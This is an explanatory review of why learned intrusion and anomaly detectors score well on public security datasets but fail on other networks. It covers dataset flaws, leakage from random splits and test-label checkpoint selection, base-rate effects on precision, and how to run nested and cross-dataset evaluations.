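# Why learned intrusion and anomaly detectors fail on systems they were not trained on, and how to reduce the failure

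## What these detectors learn, and what changes on another system

An intrusion detection system watches a network or computer and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Most of those in everyday use rely on rules. Security staff write down the pattern of a known attack, and a program such as Snort compares traffic with the list. According to *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018), rules raise few false alarms but miss attacks for which nobody has written a rule. Researchers have therefore spent decades building systems that learn from recorded activity. The learned part is a detector, a model that scores each record and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

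Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, lists many studies that report accuracy around 99% on the standard public recordings, and points out that real intrusions still often go unnoticed for weeks or months. Part of the gap between test results and real performance comes from where detectors are tested. Researchers usually report a within-dataset score, which means they train the detector on part of one recording and test it on records held back from the same recording. In deployment, the detector has to work on a different network or computer (the target system), which may look little like the one that supplied the training records (the source system).

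### Two ways to train a detector

A supervised classifier learns a boundary between normal and attack records from labelled examples of both. A common choice for network data is the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and scores each new record by how much it differs from that activity.

The classifier tends to miss unfamiliar attacks. Its boundary reflects the attacks in the training data, so a new tool whose records fall on the normal side triggers no alarm. The anomaly detector instead flags unfamiliar normal activity. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) uses a very crude detector as a baseline for more elaborate models. The detector lists every program name and file path that appeared during training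 and raises an alarm on any process whose name or path is not on the list. Malware with a new name triggers this alarm, and so does a software update that installs a new program. An intruder who uses only programs already on the machine, which security staff call "living off the land", never triggers it. Anomaly detectors can therefore also miss attacks that resemble normal use.

These detectors also depend on clean training data. If an attack is under way while the data is being recorded, the detector learns it as normal. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected data from customers of two commercial security services and found that attackers may have entered a machine before anyone installed a detector on it.

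Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that machine learning is poorly suited to intrusion detection. Learning methods are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, so they work for spam filtering, where examples of both spam and legitimate mail are plentiful. Finding new kinds of attack after learning only from normal activity is harder. Errors also have serious consequences, and network traffic varies so much that "normal" is difficult to define. The argument applies most strongly to anomaly detectors, but it also applies to supervised classifiers when attacks don't resemble those in their training data. Later measurements by Xiao and colleagues support the concern about normal activity. They tested five anomaly detectors on hosts whose normal activity kept changing, and three had false-positive rates above 23% with no attack in progress.

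### Three kinds of record

A **network flow** summarizes one connection between two machines, including its duration, the number and sizes of packets sent each way, and the flags that opened and closed it. A laptop loading a web page might produce a flow of 1.4 seconds with 12 packets out, 20 packets back and a normal closing flag. Slowloris, a tool that ties up a web server by opening connections and sending each request in fragments, produces flows that stay open far longer and carry little data. CICFlowMeter, the program behind two of the best-known datasets, computes more than 80 such numbers for each flow, none of which describes the content of the messages. If a connection has no closing flag, the program ends the flow after a timeout chosen by the user, so that setting affects the number of records.

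A **system call** is a program's request to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a process, and a trace lists the calls of one process in order. A program that prints a file might leave the trace *open, read, write, close, exit*. In the 1990s Forrest and colleagues cut traces into short overlapping runs and treated runs that were rare in normal use as suspicious. With runs of three, this trace gives *open-read-write*, *read-write-close* and *write-close-exit*. If an attacker takes over the program and makes it open a network connection after reading the file, the trace contains *open-read-socket*, which does not appear in the normal data. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues report that runs of six to eight calls work well. They also warn that the calls of a single program vary widely between users and installations. A detector trained on one machine may therefore work poorly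 on another.

A **provenance graph** records which processes acted on which files, processes and network addresses. Suppose a mail program saves an attachment, a word processor reads the file and starts a command shell, and the shell connects to an outside address. The graph has a node for each program, file and address, and an arrow for each action, labelled with its type and time. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) describes the method shared by most detectors that use these graphs. The model trains on normal activity and learns, for example, to predict the type of each arrow from the nodes around it. Its prediction error on new activity is the anomaly score. A word processor that starts a shell should produce a large error if word processors never did so during training.

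Network flows come from equipment that an intruder on a victim machine can seldom reach, but they show little of what happens inside that machine. Traces and provenance graphs show much more, but an intruder who controls the machine can tamper with them.

### The public datasets

Most recordings of real activity stay inside the organisations that made them for privacy reasons, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page, so research relies on a few public datasets. The six below were all staged by setting up machines, generating ordinary activity and then attacking the machines.

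Three of the datasets contain network flows. For UNSW-NB15, the Australian university UNSW used a commercial traffic generator to produce normal traffic and nine types of attack. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* covers five days on a small office-like network, where software imitated the habits of 25 users and attacks ran on four of the days. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 uses the same approach on Amazon's cloud, with 420 machines and 30 servers. Both CIC datasets contain errors in how software split the traffic into flows and labelled them.

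The other three datasets record activity inside computers. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (2016) describes ADFA-LD as a set of system-call traces from a single Linux machine. The dataset keeps only the names of the calls and omits details such as which file a program opened, according to *Comparison of System Call Representations for Intrusion Detection* (2019). This limits any detector that uses it. *Sequence Covering for Efficient Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (2017) found that 32 of the 746 attack traces appear whole inside the normal training traces, so the order of their calls cannot identify them as attacks. Campos calls the dataset outdated.

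DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the other two. In the third exercise of its Transparent Computing programme (E3), attackers targeted hosts with different operating systems while recording tools logged the activity. *GraphDART* (2025) lists FreeBSD for the CADETS host, Ubuntu Linux for THEIA and Windows 10 for FiveDirections. A follow-up, OpTC, recorded a larger simulated enterprise of Windows machines. *OCR-APT* (2025) gives its size as 1,000 hosts, but *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023) gives about 500. The E3 figures in the table are counts of log records and attack nodes for two of the hosts, taken from *RAPID* (2024).

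| Dataset | Year | System recorded | Size | Attack share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFA-LD | about 2012 | One Ubuntu 11.04 machine | 5,951 system-call traces | 12.5% of traces | *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* |
| DARPA E3 | 2018 | Five hosts, including FreeBSD, Ubuntu and Windows 10 | 106 million log records (THEIA), 42 million (CADETS) | 0.003% (THEIA) and 0.013% (CADETS) of graph nodes in the test period | *RAPID*, *GraphDART* |
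| DARPA OpTC | 2020 (release) | 500 to 1,000 Windows hosts | Over 17 billion events | 0.024% of graph nodes in one evaluated subset | *Stepping out of Flatland*, *OCR-APT* |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Laboratory network | 2.5 million flows | 12.6% of flows | UNSW, Campos |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | Laboratory network, 12 victim machines | 2.8 million flows | 19.7% of flows | Campos |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | 420 machines and 30 servers on Amazon's cloud | About 16 million flows | About 17% of flows | Campos |

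In the three flow datasets, the attack share (the fraction of records that belong to attacks) depends on how the experiment was set up. According to the dataset catalogue of fkie-cad, a German research group, UNSW-NB15 combines two runs, one with one attack per second and one with ten. The share also depends on the software that divides traffic into flows. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* include a version of UNSW-NB15 in another flow format, in which attacks are 5.4% of flows. These shares are therefore not estimates of how often real networks are attacked.

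### Overfitting and three kinds of shift

A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training records that do not hold for other records. Overfitting usually shows up as worse performance on held-out data. But a detector can also overfit to a whole recording, and held-out records from that recording do not expose the problem because they share the peculiarity. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the FTP password-guessing attack ran on 14 February 2018 from 10:32 to 12:09, from one machine against one server, and the institute used the attack schedule, the addresses and the ports to assign the labels. A classifier with access to the sender's address could detect that attack perfectly by memorising the address, but it would be useless anywhere else. The address is a shortcut, a feature that separates attacks from normal activity in one dataset for reasons unrelated to attack behaviour. Researchers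 usually delete addresses before training, as Campos did, but other shortcuts are harder to spot.

Even a detector that uses no shortcuts can fail, because the target system can differ from the source in three ways. In what follows, *x* is the measured features of a record and *y* is its true label, attack or normal.

**The distribution of inputs**, *x*, changes. Another network has different services, connection speeds and working hours, and another operating system has different programs and system calls. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of each process's activity was absent from the training data. In the E3 dataset, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar records. On a real host, only about 65% did, and for about one process in five, every record was unfamiliar. E3 therefore barely tests anomaly detectors on highly unfamiliar activity, which they handle worst.

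The **attack share**, the distribution of *y*, can change even when attack records and normal records each look as they did before. Attacks usually make up a much smaller share of the records than they did in the laboratory.

**What counts as an attack** can differ between systems, so the same activity *x* can need a different label *y*. A remote login at three in the morning may be routine at a hosting company and alarming at a primary school. Labels can also differ because studies apply different labelling rules to the same activity. *Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) notes that DARPA published the Transparent Computing data without labels. On the Trace host of E3, the labels in *threaTrace* (2021) mark about 67,000 of 2.5 million nodes as attacks, or 2.7%, while *HIDBench* (2026) counts four malicious events among 106,395 in its own selection from the same host. OpTC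 also lacks labels for individual events. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) found that the most common rule, which marks every flow out of a compromised machine as malicious, labels about 25,000 flows as malicious, including legitimate traffic. Marking only the flows of known malicious processes gives far fewer, but misses some documented attacks because a standard Windows service carried them. A detector trained under one rule and scored under another can therefore appear to fail even when the activity is the same.

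### Scoring a detector

True positives (TP) are the number of attack records that a detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are the number it misses. False positives (FP) are the number of normal records it flags, and true negatives (TN) are the number it does not flag.

- Recall is the fraction of attack records flagged: TP / (TP + FN). It is also called the true-positive rate, TPR.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the fraction of normal records flagged: FP / (FP + TN).
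- Precision is the fraction of alarms that are real attacks: TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either one is low.
- MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between predictions and labels: (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)). Chance gives 0 and perfection 1.
- AUROC is the probability that a random attack record scores above a random normal one. Chance gives 0.5. It needs no threshold.

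Plain accuracy, the fraction of records judged correctly, is of little use here. If one record in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. On the CADETS host of E3, Guerra and colleagues measured a precision of 0.883 but an F1 of 0.007 for a detector named Velox, because 88% of its alarms were correct but it missed nearly all the attack processes. On the Trace host, another detector, Magic, reached an AUROC of 0.997 but caught no attack process at its chosen threshold. That AUROC means an attack process ranks above 99.7% of normal ones on average, but the 0.3% ranked above it can still be thousands of processes.

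The attack share explains why. Call it *p*. Of all records, a fraction *p*·TPR are attacks that raise an alarm, and a fraction (1 − *p*)·FPR are normal records that raise one. So

precision = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR)

A detector might have a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 on a system where one record in 10,000 belongs to an attack. In a million records, it would flag 95 of the 100 attack records and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Its precision would be 95 / 10,094, or 0.94%, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. On data with the attack share of CIC-IDS2017, 19.7%, the same detector would have a precision of 96%. Precision, F1 and MCC change between the two cases because they depend on *p*, while recall, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same.

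Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that *p*, the fraction of records that come from an intrusion, is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms are genuine. Lowering recall to 0.7 only reduces that share to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. Axelsson also doubted that staff would keep responding if half of all alarms were false, but his evidence came from studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment on security staff. The arithmetic is too harsh for a noisy attack today, which may generate thousands of flows that an analyst can handle as one incident.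 It is about right for quiet attacks, such as those in the CADETS test period in E3, which has one attack node in roughly 8,000.

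## Splitting the data so that the score reflects unseen attacks

A within-dataset score depends on how the recording is divided into training and test records. Researchers usually shuffle all the records and hold out, say, 30% for testing. This would be fair if the records were independent, but attack records come in bursts. A password-guessing tool makes one failed login after another, and each attempt leaves a flow much like the one before. CIC-IDS2017 contains 13,832 flows from Patator, one such tool, and Campos counted only two campaigns among them. After a shuffle, almost every Patator flow in the test set closely resembles flows in the training set that are already labeled as attacks, so a model can score well by memorizing the training flows.

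Randomly splitting flows leaks even small attack campaigns into the training set. CIC-IDS2017 has only 21 flows of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form. If each flow has a 30% chance of landing in the test set, the chance that all 21 land there, leaving none to train on, is 0.3²¹, or about 1 in 100 billion. In *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN*, Fard, Komarov and Wunder (2026) measured this leakage in a dataset of 42 separate recording runs from a 5G test network and found that random splitting divided 41 of the runs between two or more sides of the split.

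### Four ways to split

Suppose a recording covers five days on one network, with 20,000 normal flows a day. Monday has no attack. On Tuesday, campaign A guesses passwords on a file server (4,000 flows). On Wednesday, campaign B guesses passwords on a remote-login server (3,000 flows). On Thursday, campaign C ties up a web server (5,000 flows). On Friday, campaign D scans the network for open ports (8,000 flows). Another organisation has made a similar recording of its own network.

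| Split | Rounds | Held out in the first round | New to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | About 800 flows of A, 600 of B, 1,000 of C, 1,600 of D and 20,000 normal flows | Nothing |
| Leave-one-campaign-out | 4 | All 4,000 flows of A and Tuesday's normal traffic | Campaign A and one day of normal traffic |
| Chronological, trained on Monday to Wednesday | 1 | C, D and the normal traffic of Thursday and Friday | Two types of attack and two later days |
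| Leave-one-dataset-out | 2 | The whole recording from the other organisation | Another network, with its own normal traffic and attacks |

**k-fold cross-validation** randomly splits the records into *k* equal groups, called folds. The model trains on all folds but one and is tested on the one left out, and this repeats until every fold has been used for testing. The final score is the average across these tests. In the stratified version, each fold has the same proportion of every class. Averaging makes the score steadier, but every fold still contains records from every campaign, so the model is still tested on campaigns it saw in training. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the method only separates training records from validation records, which are used to compare models during development. The researcher still has to set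 aside the final test records beforehand.

**Leave-one-campaign-out** keeps each campaign whole and holds out one at a time. If A is held out, the model can still learn about password guessing from B. C is the only example of an attack that ties up a server, so holding it out tests whether the model can catch a new type of attack. Normal traffic also needs to be held out in whole days or other blocks of time. Otherwise the test measures false alarms on normal flows recorded close in time to flows the model was trained on.

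**A chronological split** trains on the earlier part of the recording and tests on the later part. It resembles deployment, where a detector cannot train on future traffic, but it gives only one score, which depends heavily on the order of the attacks. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) trained three kinds of model to sort the flows of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 into fifteen classes. With a random split, their macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, was 0.79 to 0.82. When trained on the first 60% of the recording and tested on the rest, they scored about 0.02. Seven types of attack appeared only after the cut, and the models caught none of them. A fifteen-class score makes this look worse than it would for a detector that only separates attacks from normal traffic, because a model cannot name a class it has never seen. But the models mostly labeled the new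 attacks as normal traffic, not as other attacks.

The same study tried training on the first 60% of *each class*, and the scores returned to about 0.8. It concludes that known attacks change little over time and that new types cause the collapse. The second conclusion is convincing, but the first is less so because this split cuts individual campaigns in two, and the end of a campaign looks much like its beginning. The study also warns that software that read the dates month-first compressed the ten recording days into two, which would ruin any split by time.

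**Leave-one-dataset-out** repeats the cross-dataset test with each dataset as the target in turn. It is the only one of the four in which the monitored network changes between training and testing. The next section covers its results.

### What happened when Campos held out campaigns

Campos first reproduced the usual results with random splits, then retested models with whole campaigns held out. The table gives the best scores for telling attacks from normal traffic. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. CNS-IDS2017 is a version of CIC-IDS2017 in which other researchers repaired the faulty flows and labels.

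| Dataset | Split | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random 70/30 | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Stratified 10-fold | Random forest | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Campaigns held out | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| CNS-IDS2017 | Campaigns held out | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Campaigns held out | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

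On CIC-IDS2017, the best model missed more than half of the attack flows when its training data excluded flows from the same campaign. The models did worse when they had to identify the type of attack, with a best F1 of 0.506. One model recognised only 0.5% of Patator flows, even though it had trained on password guessing against a different service in the other Patator campaign.

Leakage does not explain the whole fall from 0.997 to 0.596. The corrected dataset scored 0.949 with campaigns held out, so faulty records caused much of the drop. A random split probably hides such faults. If the software consistently mislabelled or wrongly divided a campaign's flows, a model trained on half of them learns the same mistake and is scored as correct for repeating it. But the correction also changed the test, because Campos kept only successful attacks in that version. Campos gives no random-split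 score for CNS-IDS2017, so the size of the leak there is unknown.

The two sets of runs on CIC-IDS2017 differed in more than the split. The random-split models used default settings on unbalanced data, while for the stricter test Campos limited the depth of the trees and discarded some normal flows from training. The figure of 0.596 is also the highest from eight model settings, all scored on the same held-out campaigns, so it is slightly too high.

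The campaigns are partly guesswork because public datasets don't label which flows belong to which campaign. Campos sometimes used the recording day as a stand-in. Some attack types ran on a single day, so holding out that day would have left no example of them in training. Campos therefore merged similar attacks, such as five tools for overloading a server, into one class. The model then had to recognise one tool after training on the others. This is a harder test than removing near-copies, and a more useful one for someone who expects attackers to bring new tools.

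A campaign split can be an easy test, as it is on UNSW-NB15. With experiments held out, a random forest reached 99.3% balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on attacks and the recall on normal traffic. But every attack type appears in all four experiments that Campos counted, so the training experiments always contained the same kinds of attack as the held-out one, from the same traffic generator. When the forest had to classify attacks by type, its balanced accuracy fell to 38.2%. Training a separate model for each attack type worked better, with recall above 95% for all but one type.

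### Choosing what to hold out

The right unit to split by depends on the data, and it is not always the campaign. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) studied a related task, identifying the type of application behind encrypted traffic, and changed only the split on two collections of flows. In the first, each recording contained a single application. Their model's macro-F1 fell from 0.992 under a random split to 0.567 when they kept each recording entirely in training or entirely in test. In the second, from a national research network, grouping flows by day did not meaningfully change the score (0.781 against 0.780), and neither did holding out client machines. Holding out servers cut the score to 0.588.

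Their remedy is a quick check before training the real model. They train a small decision tree on one identifier at a time, such as the server address or the name of the recording, and score it under each candidate split. In the first collection, a tree trained only on the recording's name scored 0.983 under a random split and exactly 0 when they held out whole recordings. They recommend the split under which no such tree does better than always guessing the most common class. If no split achieves this, the data cannot support the claim.

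Even with a careful split, an identifier can still reveal the label. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, used 126 recordings of attacks on household and industrial devices. Random splitting raised recall on some attacks by up to 14 percentage points compared with holding out whole recordings. But when they gave a tree-based model the time of each flow, its macro-F1 rose from 92.6% to 99.3% even with whole recordings held out. The experimenters had run each type of attack in its own period, often across several recordings, so the model could identify the attack from the timestamp. Preventing this requires holding out the whole period or deleting the timestamps.

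All of these splits need information that some datasets no longer contain. Campos rejected the versions of the public datasets converted to a common flow format, because they merge all flows into one file and lose the time boundaries. Anyone preparing data should keep the timestamps, addresses and recording names in separate columns that are used for splitting but not as model inputs.

### Leaks that remain after a good split

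Detectors that analyse sequences often cut the record into overlapping windows. If each window covers 100 flows and starts 50 flows after the previous one starts, neighbouring windows share 50 flows. When one neighbour goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the shared flows appear in both, as *ST-GAT* (2026) points out. Dividing the flows before cutting the windows prevents this.

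Preprocessing can leak information in a similar way. Before training, researchers often rescale each feature using its average and spread, fill in missing values with the median, or keep only the features that best predict the label. If they do this on the whole dataset, information from the test records enters the model. *ST-GAT* cites a comparison by Bouke and Abdullah of six kinds of classifier on three datasets, in which leaky preprocessing raised accuracy by different amounts for different classifiers. Researchers can prevent this leak by fitting each preprocessing step on the training records alone, and refitting it in each round of cross-validation. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does so, but warns that its random folds still place records from the same campaign in both the training and test data,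 which clean preprocessing doesn't fix.

A more serious leak comes from using the test labels to choose the model. While a neural network trains, the software saves copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals. Some checkpoints score better than others on the test data partly by luck, so reporting the best score tends to overstate the model's performance. If seven scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, the highest would lie on average about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. Checkpoints of one model resemble each other, so the real bias is usually smaller, but it is always upward.

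In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) inspected the published programs of nine detectors that use provenance graphs and found that four used test labels directly. Orthrus and Velox chose checkpoints by their test scores. ThreaTrace accepted models based on their test precision and recall, and MAGIC set its alarm threshold from the test results. MAGIC also deleted training activity connected to nodes that the labels mark as attacks. Guerra and colleagues instead keep such processes in the training data, because a real detector would have seen their earlier, normal behaviour before anyone knew what they would do later.

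Moon and colleagues scored the detectors with attack detection precision (ADP), which measures how well a detector finds at least one attack node from each campaign. The calculation ranks nodes from highest to lowest anomaly score and records, at each rank, the precision so far and the fraction of campaigns with at least one attack node found. ADP is the area under the curve of the highest fraction reached at each precision. For example, if there are two campaigns and the only attack nodes near the top of the list are one from the first campaign in first place and one from the second in tenth, the detector finds half the campaigns at a precision of 1 and both at 0.2, which gives an ADP of about 0.6. ADP is close to 1 only if the detector reaches every campaign while nearly all the nodes listed so far are attack nodes.

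They trained 40 copies of each of two detectors on each of two hosts from the DARPA E3 exercise and saved seven checkpoints per copy. The table gives the average ADP for the checkpoint that scored best on the test data and for the last checkpoint, which can be chosen without labels.

| Host | Detector | Best checkpoint by test labels | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
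| CADETS | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33, close to half in each case, though the better detector on each host stayed the better one. Moon and colleagues then tested whether training had gone on too long, so that some earlier checkpoint was better for every copy. They chose each copy's checkpoint by the average test score of the other 39. For Orthrus on CADETS this gave 0.257, no better than the last checkpoint, so most of the gain came from choosing the checkpoint that happened to score best on the test for each copy. The effect is smaller elsewhere. Across 30 configurations the median fall was 0.032, and four did not fall.

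A comparison between detectors may therefore still be valid despite this leak, even though the scores are not. Invalid scores are a problem for anyone deciding whether a detector is good enough to deploy, rather than which of two is better.

### What cross-validation can choose

Cross-validation can only help choose among models; it does not change what each model learns. A choice based on held-out groups is useful only if those groups differ from the training data in the way the target system will. Holding out attack campaigns from one network helps estimate how well a detector will handle new campaigns on that network, but gives very little information about how it will handle another company's normal traffic.

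Even holding out whole sources may not lead to a better choice of settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing settings for image-recognition models that are trained on several kinds of image and tested on another. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 67.0% when settings were chosen by performance on held-back images of the training kinds, 63.8% when they were chosen by leaving out one training kind at a time, and 68.9% when they were chosen using the test kind itself, which is cheating but gives a reference point. Leaving out one kind at a time most resembles the real problem, but it did worst. Most of the difference came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between image and label changes from one kind to the next. Without that dataset, the first two averages are 69.5% and 68.7%.

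A more recent test of the idea also found no clear benefit. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed a selection rule on two image datasets, fixed it, and tested it on 14 new targets from two others. The rule used ordinary validation to shortlist 16 settings, then picked the one with the best and steadiest scores on left-out sources. It gained an average of 0.097 percentage points over ordinary validation alone (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), with five wins and nine losses. By construction, the chosen settings scored at least as well on the left-out sources as those chosen by ordinary validation, but that improvement did not carry over to the targets.

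Neither study used intrusion data. Ordinary validation on intrusion data also suffers from near-copies, so grouped selection could help more there, but these results give no reason to count on it. The case for holding out whole groups is much stronger for measuring a detector than for tuning one.

Another approach is to correct ordinary cross-validation for a known target. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed this in 2007, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the method. It multiplies the error on each validation record by a weight,

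*w*(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*) / *p*_source(*x*),

so that records common on the target and rare on the source count for more. With enough data, the weighted average approaches the error on the target. The method needs unlabelled records from the target to estimate the weights, and it assumes that the same activity has the same label on both systems. It also cannot account for activity that never occurs on the source, which is often what causes trouble in intrusion detection.

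### A nested procedure for selecting settings

Using the same held-out campaigns to choose the settings and compute the final score makes the score too high, for the same reason that picking the best checkpoint inflates ADP. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing settings in an inner loop and computing the score in an outer loop, on campaigns the inner loop did not use.

1. Decide what will be new in deployment (campaigns, tools, hosts or networks) and divide the data into groups of that kind, including blocks of normal activity.
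2. Set one group aside as the outer test. Nothing about it may influence any choice.
3. Among the remaining groups, leave out one at a time. For each candidate setting, fit the preprocessing and the model on the others and score the group left out. Treat the number of training passes as one of the settings.
4. Choose the setting with the best average over those inner rounds. If missing a whole type of attack would be costly, choose by the worst round instead, but decide this before seeing any scores.
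5. Train again with that setting on all groups except the outer test, then score the outer test once.
6. Repeat from step 2 with each group as the outer test, and report every score as well as the average.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, works on a new group. The chosen settings may differ between rounds. The model for deployment comes from running steps 3 to 5 on all the data, with no outer test. The alarm threshold can come from the same inner rounds, because the model that scores each record there did not train on that record's group. Fard and colleagues set their threshold from scores of this kind.

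The number of training runs grows quickly. With six campaigns and ten candidate settings, each outer round needs 5 × 10 inner training runs and one final run, for a total of 306. Fard and colleagues calculated that full tuning for each of their ten random splits would take 560 searches. They tuned on one split and used those settings for all ten. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but data that helped choose the settings could then appear in the test sets of the other splits, which reintroduces a little leakage.

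With few groups, a simpler design may be the only one possible. Guerra and colleagues test on the last period of each E3 recording and take both training and validation data from before it. They use validation attacks to choose the checkpoint and normal validation activity to set the threshold. They do not require validation data to always come after training data, because that would leave too few attacks for choosing a checkpoint or waste normal activity. In another dataset, ATLASv2, the attacks on each host fall in one period and share much of their code. This left no independent attacks for validation, so they fixed the number of training passes in advance.

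The final score is also uncertain when there are few groups, however many records they contain. Fard and colleagues had only ten recording runs without attacks and put one in each test set. They could not estimate how often such a run would raise a false alarm, because the rate for a single run is either 0% or 100%. When one score covers all the flows, large campaigns can also hide failures on small ones. CIC-IDS2017 has 128,025 flows from a single attack that floods a server from many machines, and 1,956 from machines under an attacker's remote control. A detector could miss all 1,956 and lose hardly any overall recall. Reporting recall for each campaign, along with the number of campaigns, makes such a failure visible.

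## Measuring the drop on another network

A cross-dataset test measures how a model trained on one dataset performs, without retraining, on another recorded on a different network. It changes both the attacks and the network, whereas holding out attack campaigns changes only the attacks. With public data, it is the closest a researcher can come to installing a detector at a new site.

### Running a cross-dataset test on network flows

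1. Keep only the features that both datasets measure in the same way, or recompute the features of both from the raw packets with one program. Delete addresses, timestamps and other identifiers.
2. Reduce the labels to the ones both datasets share, which usually means attack and normal. Keep the original attack names in a separate column, so that recall can be reported for each type.
3. Fit every preprocessing step, model setting and alarm threshold on the source alone, and apply them unchanged to the target.
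4. Train on each dataset in turn and score all of them. The results fill a matrix with one row per source and one column per target. The diagonal holds the within-dataset scores, which should come from the same matched features and, where the data allow it, from held-out campaigns.
5. Leave the target's attack share as it is in the recording. Report recall and the false-positive rate next to F1 or MCC.

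Matching features between datasets can discard a lot of information. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared UNSW-NB15 with TON_IoT, a dataset that includes traffic from internet-connected devices. Only seven features appeared in both: duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets sent each way. A random forest had an accuracy of 95.1% within UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% within TON_IoT, but 38.1% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and 39.5% in the other direction. Some of the drop may come from losing features, because the within-dataset models used every feature in their dataset. Testing within each dataset on the same seven features would have shown how much.

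Recomputing features from raw packets avoids most of this loss. The University of Queensland has done this for several public datasets, converting them to one flow format with 43 features. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, used its versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Denial of service was the only attack type in both datasets, so they reduced the task to telling attacks from normal traffic.

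Testers can easily err by fitting a new feature scale on the target, which gives the model a different input for identical activity. A common method rescales each feature so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. If flows last from almost 0 to 120 seconds on the source and from almost 0 to 600 seconds on the target, a 60-second flow becomes about 0.5 on the source's scale but about 0.1 on the target's. Refitting sometimes helps, but it adapts the detector and needs its own test. Atif and Ali reused the source's limits for extreme values, capping each feature at a level calculated from UNSW-NB15 and applying the same caps to CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

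One study used the target dataset's labels to choose features, which a cross-dataset test should not do. It trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 with three feature sets and kept the one that scored best on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The cross-dataset F1 scores were 0.049, 0.028 and 0.812. All three sets scored 0.997 within UNSW-NB15, so those scores could not have shown which set would transfer best. The 0.812 shows what is possible with labelled data from the target, and it overstates how well a detector would do on a network without labels.

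### Comparing a score with flagging everything

F1 depends on the attack share, so it needs a baseline. A detector that flags every record has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the attack share *p*, which gives

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

A detector that flags every record as an attack gets an F1 of 0.08 when 4% of records are attacks, 0.67 when half are, and 0.88 when 78% are. Hossain and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached an F1 of 0.875 on TON_IoT after training on UNSW-NB15, far above the random forest's 0.490. But the accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that about 78% of the test records were attacks, and the linear model flagged nearly every record.

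Testing on equal numbers of attack and normal flows also makes a detector look better than it is. Atif and Ali used 50,000 of each, so flagging every flow would give an F1 of 0.667. Their RoBERTa language model, trained to read each flow as a line of text, had an F1 of 0.658 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and flagged 78% of the normal flows. XGBoost did better, with a recall of 0.87, a false-positive rate of 0.27 and a precision of 0.76. But attacks make up only 12% of the full dataset, where the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.30.

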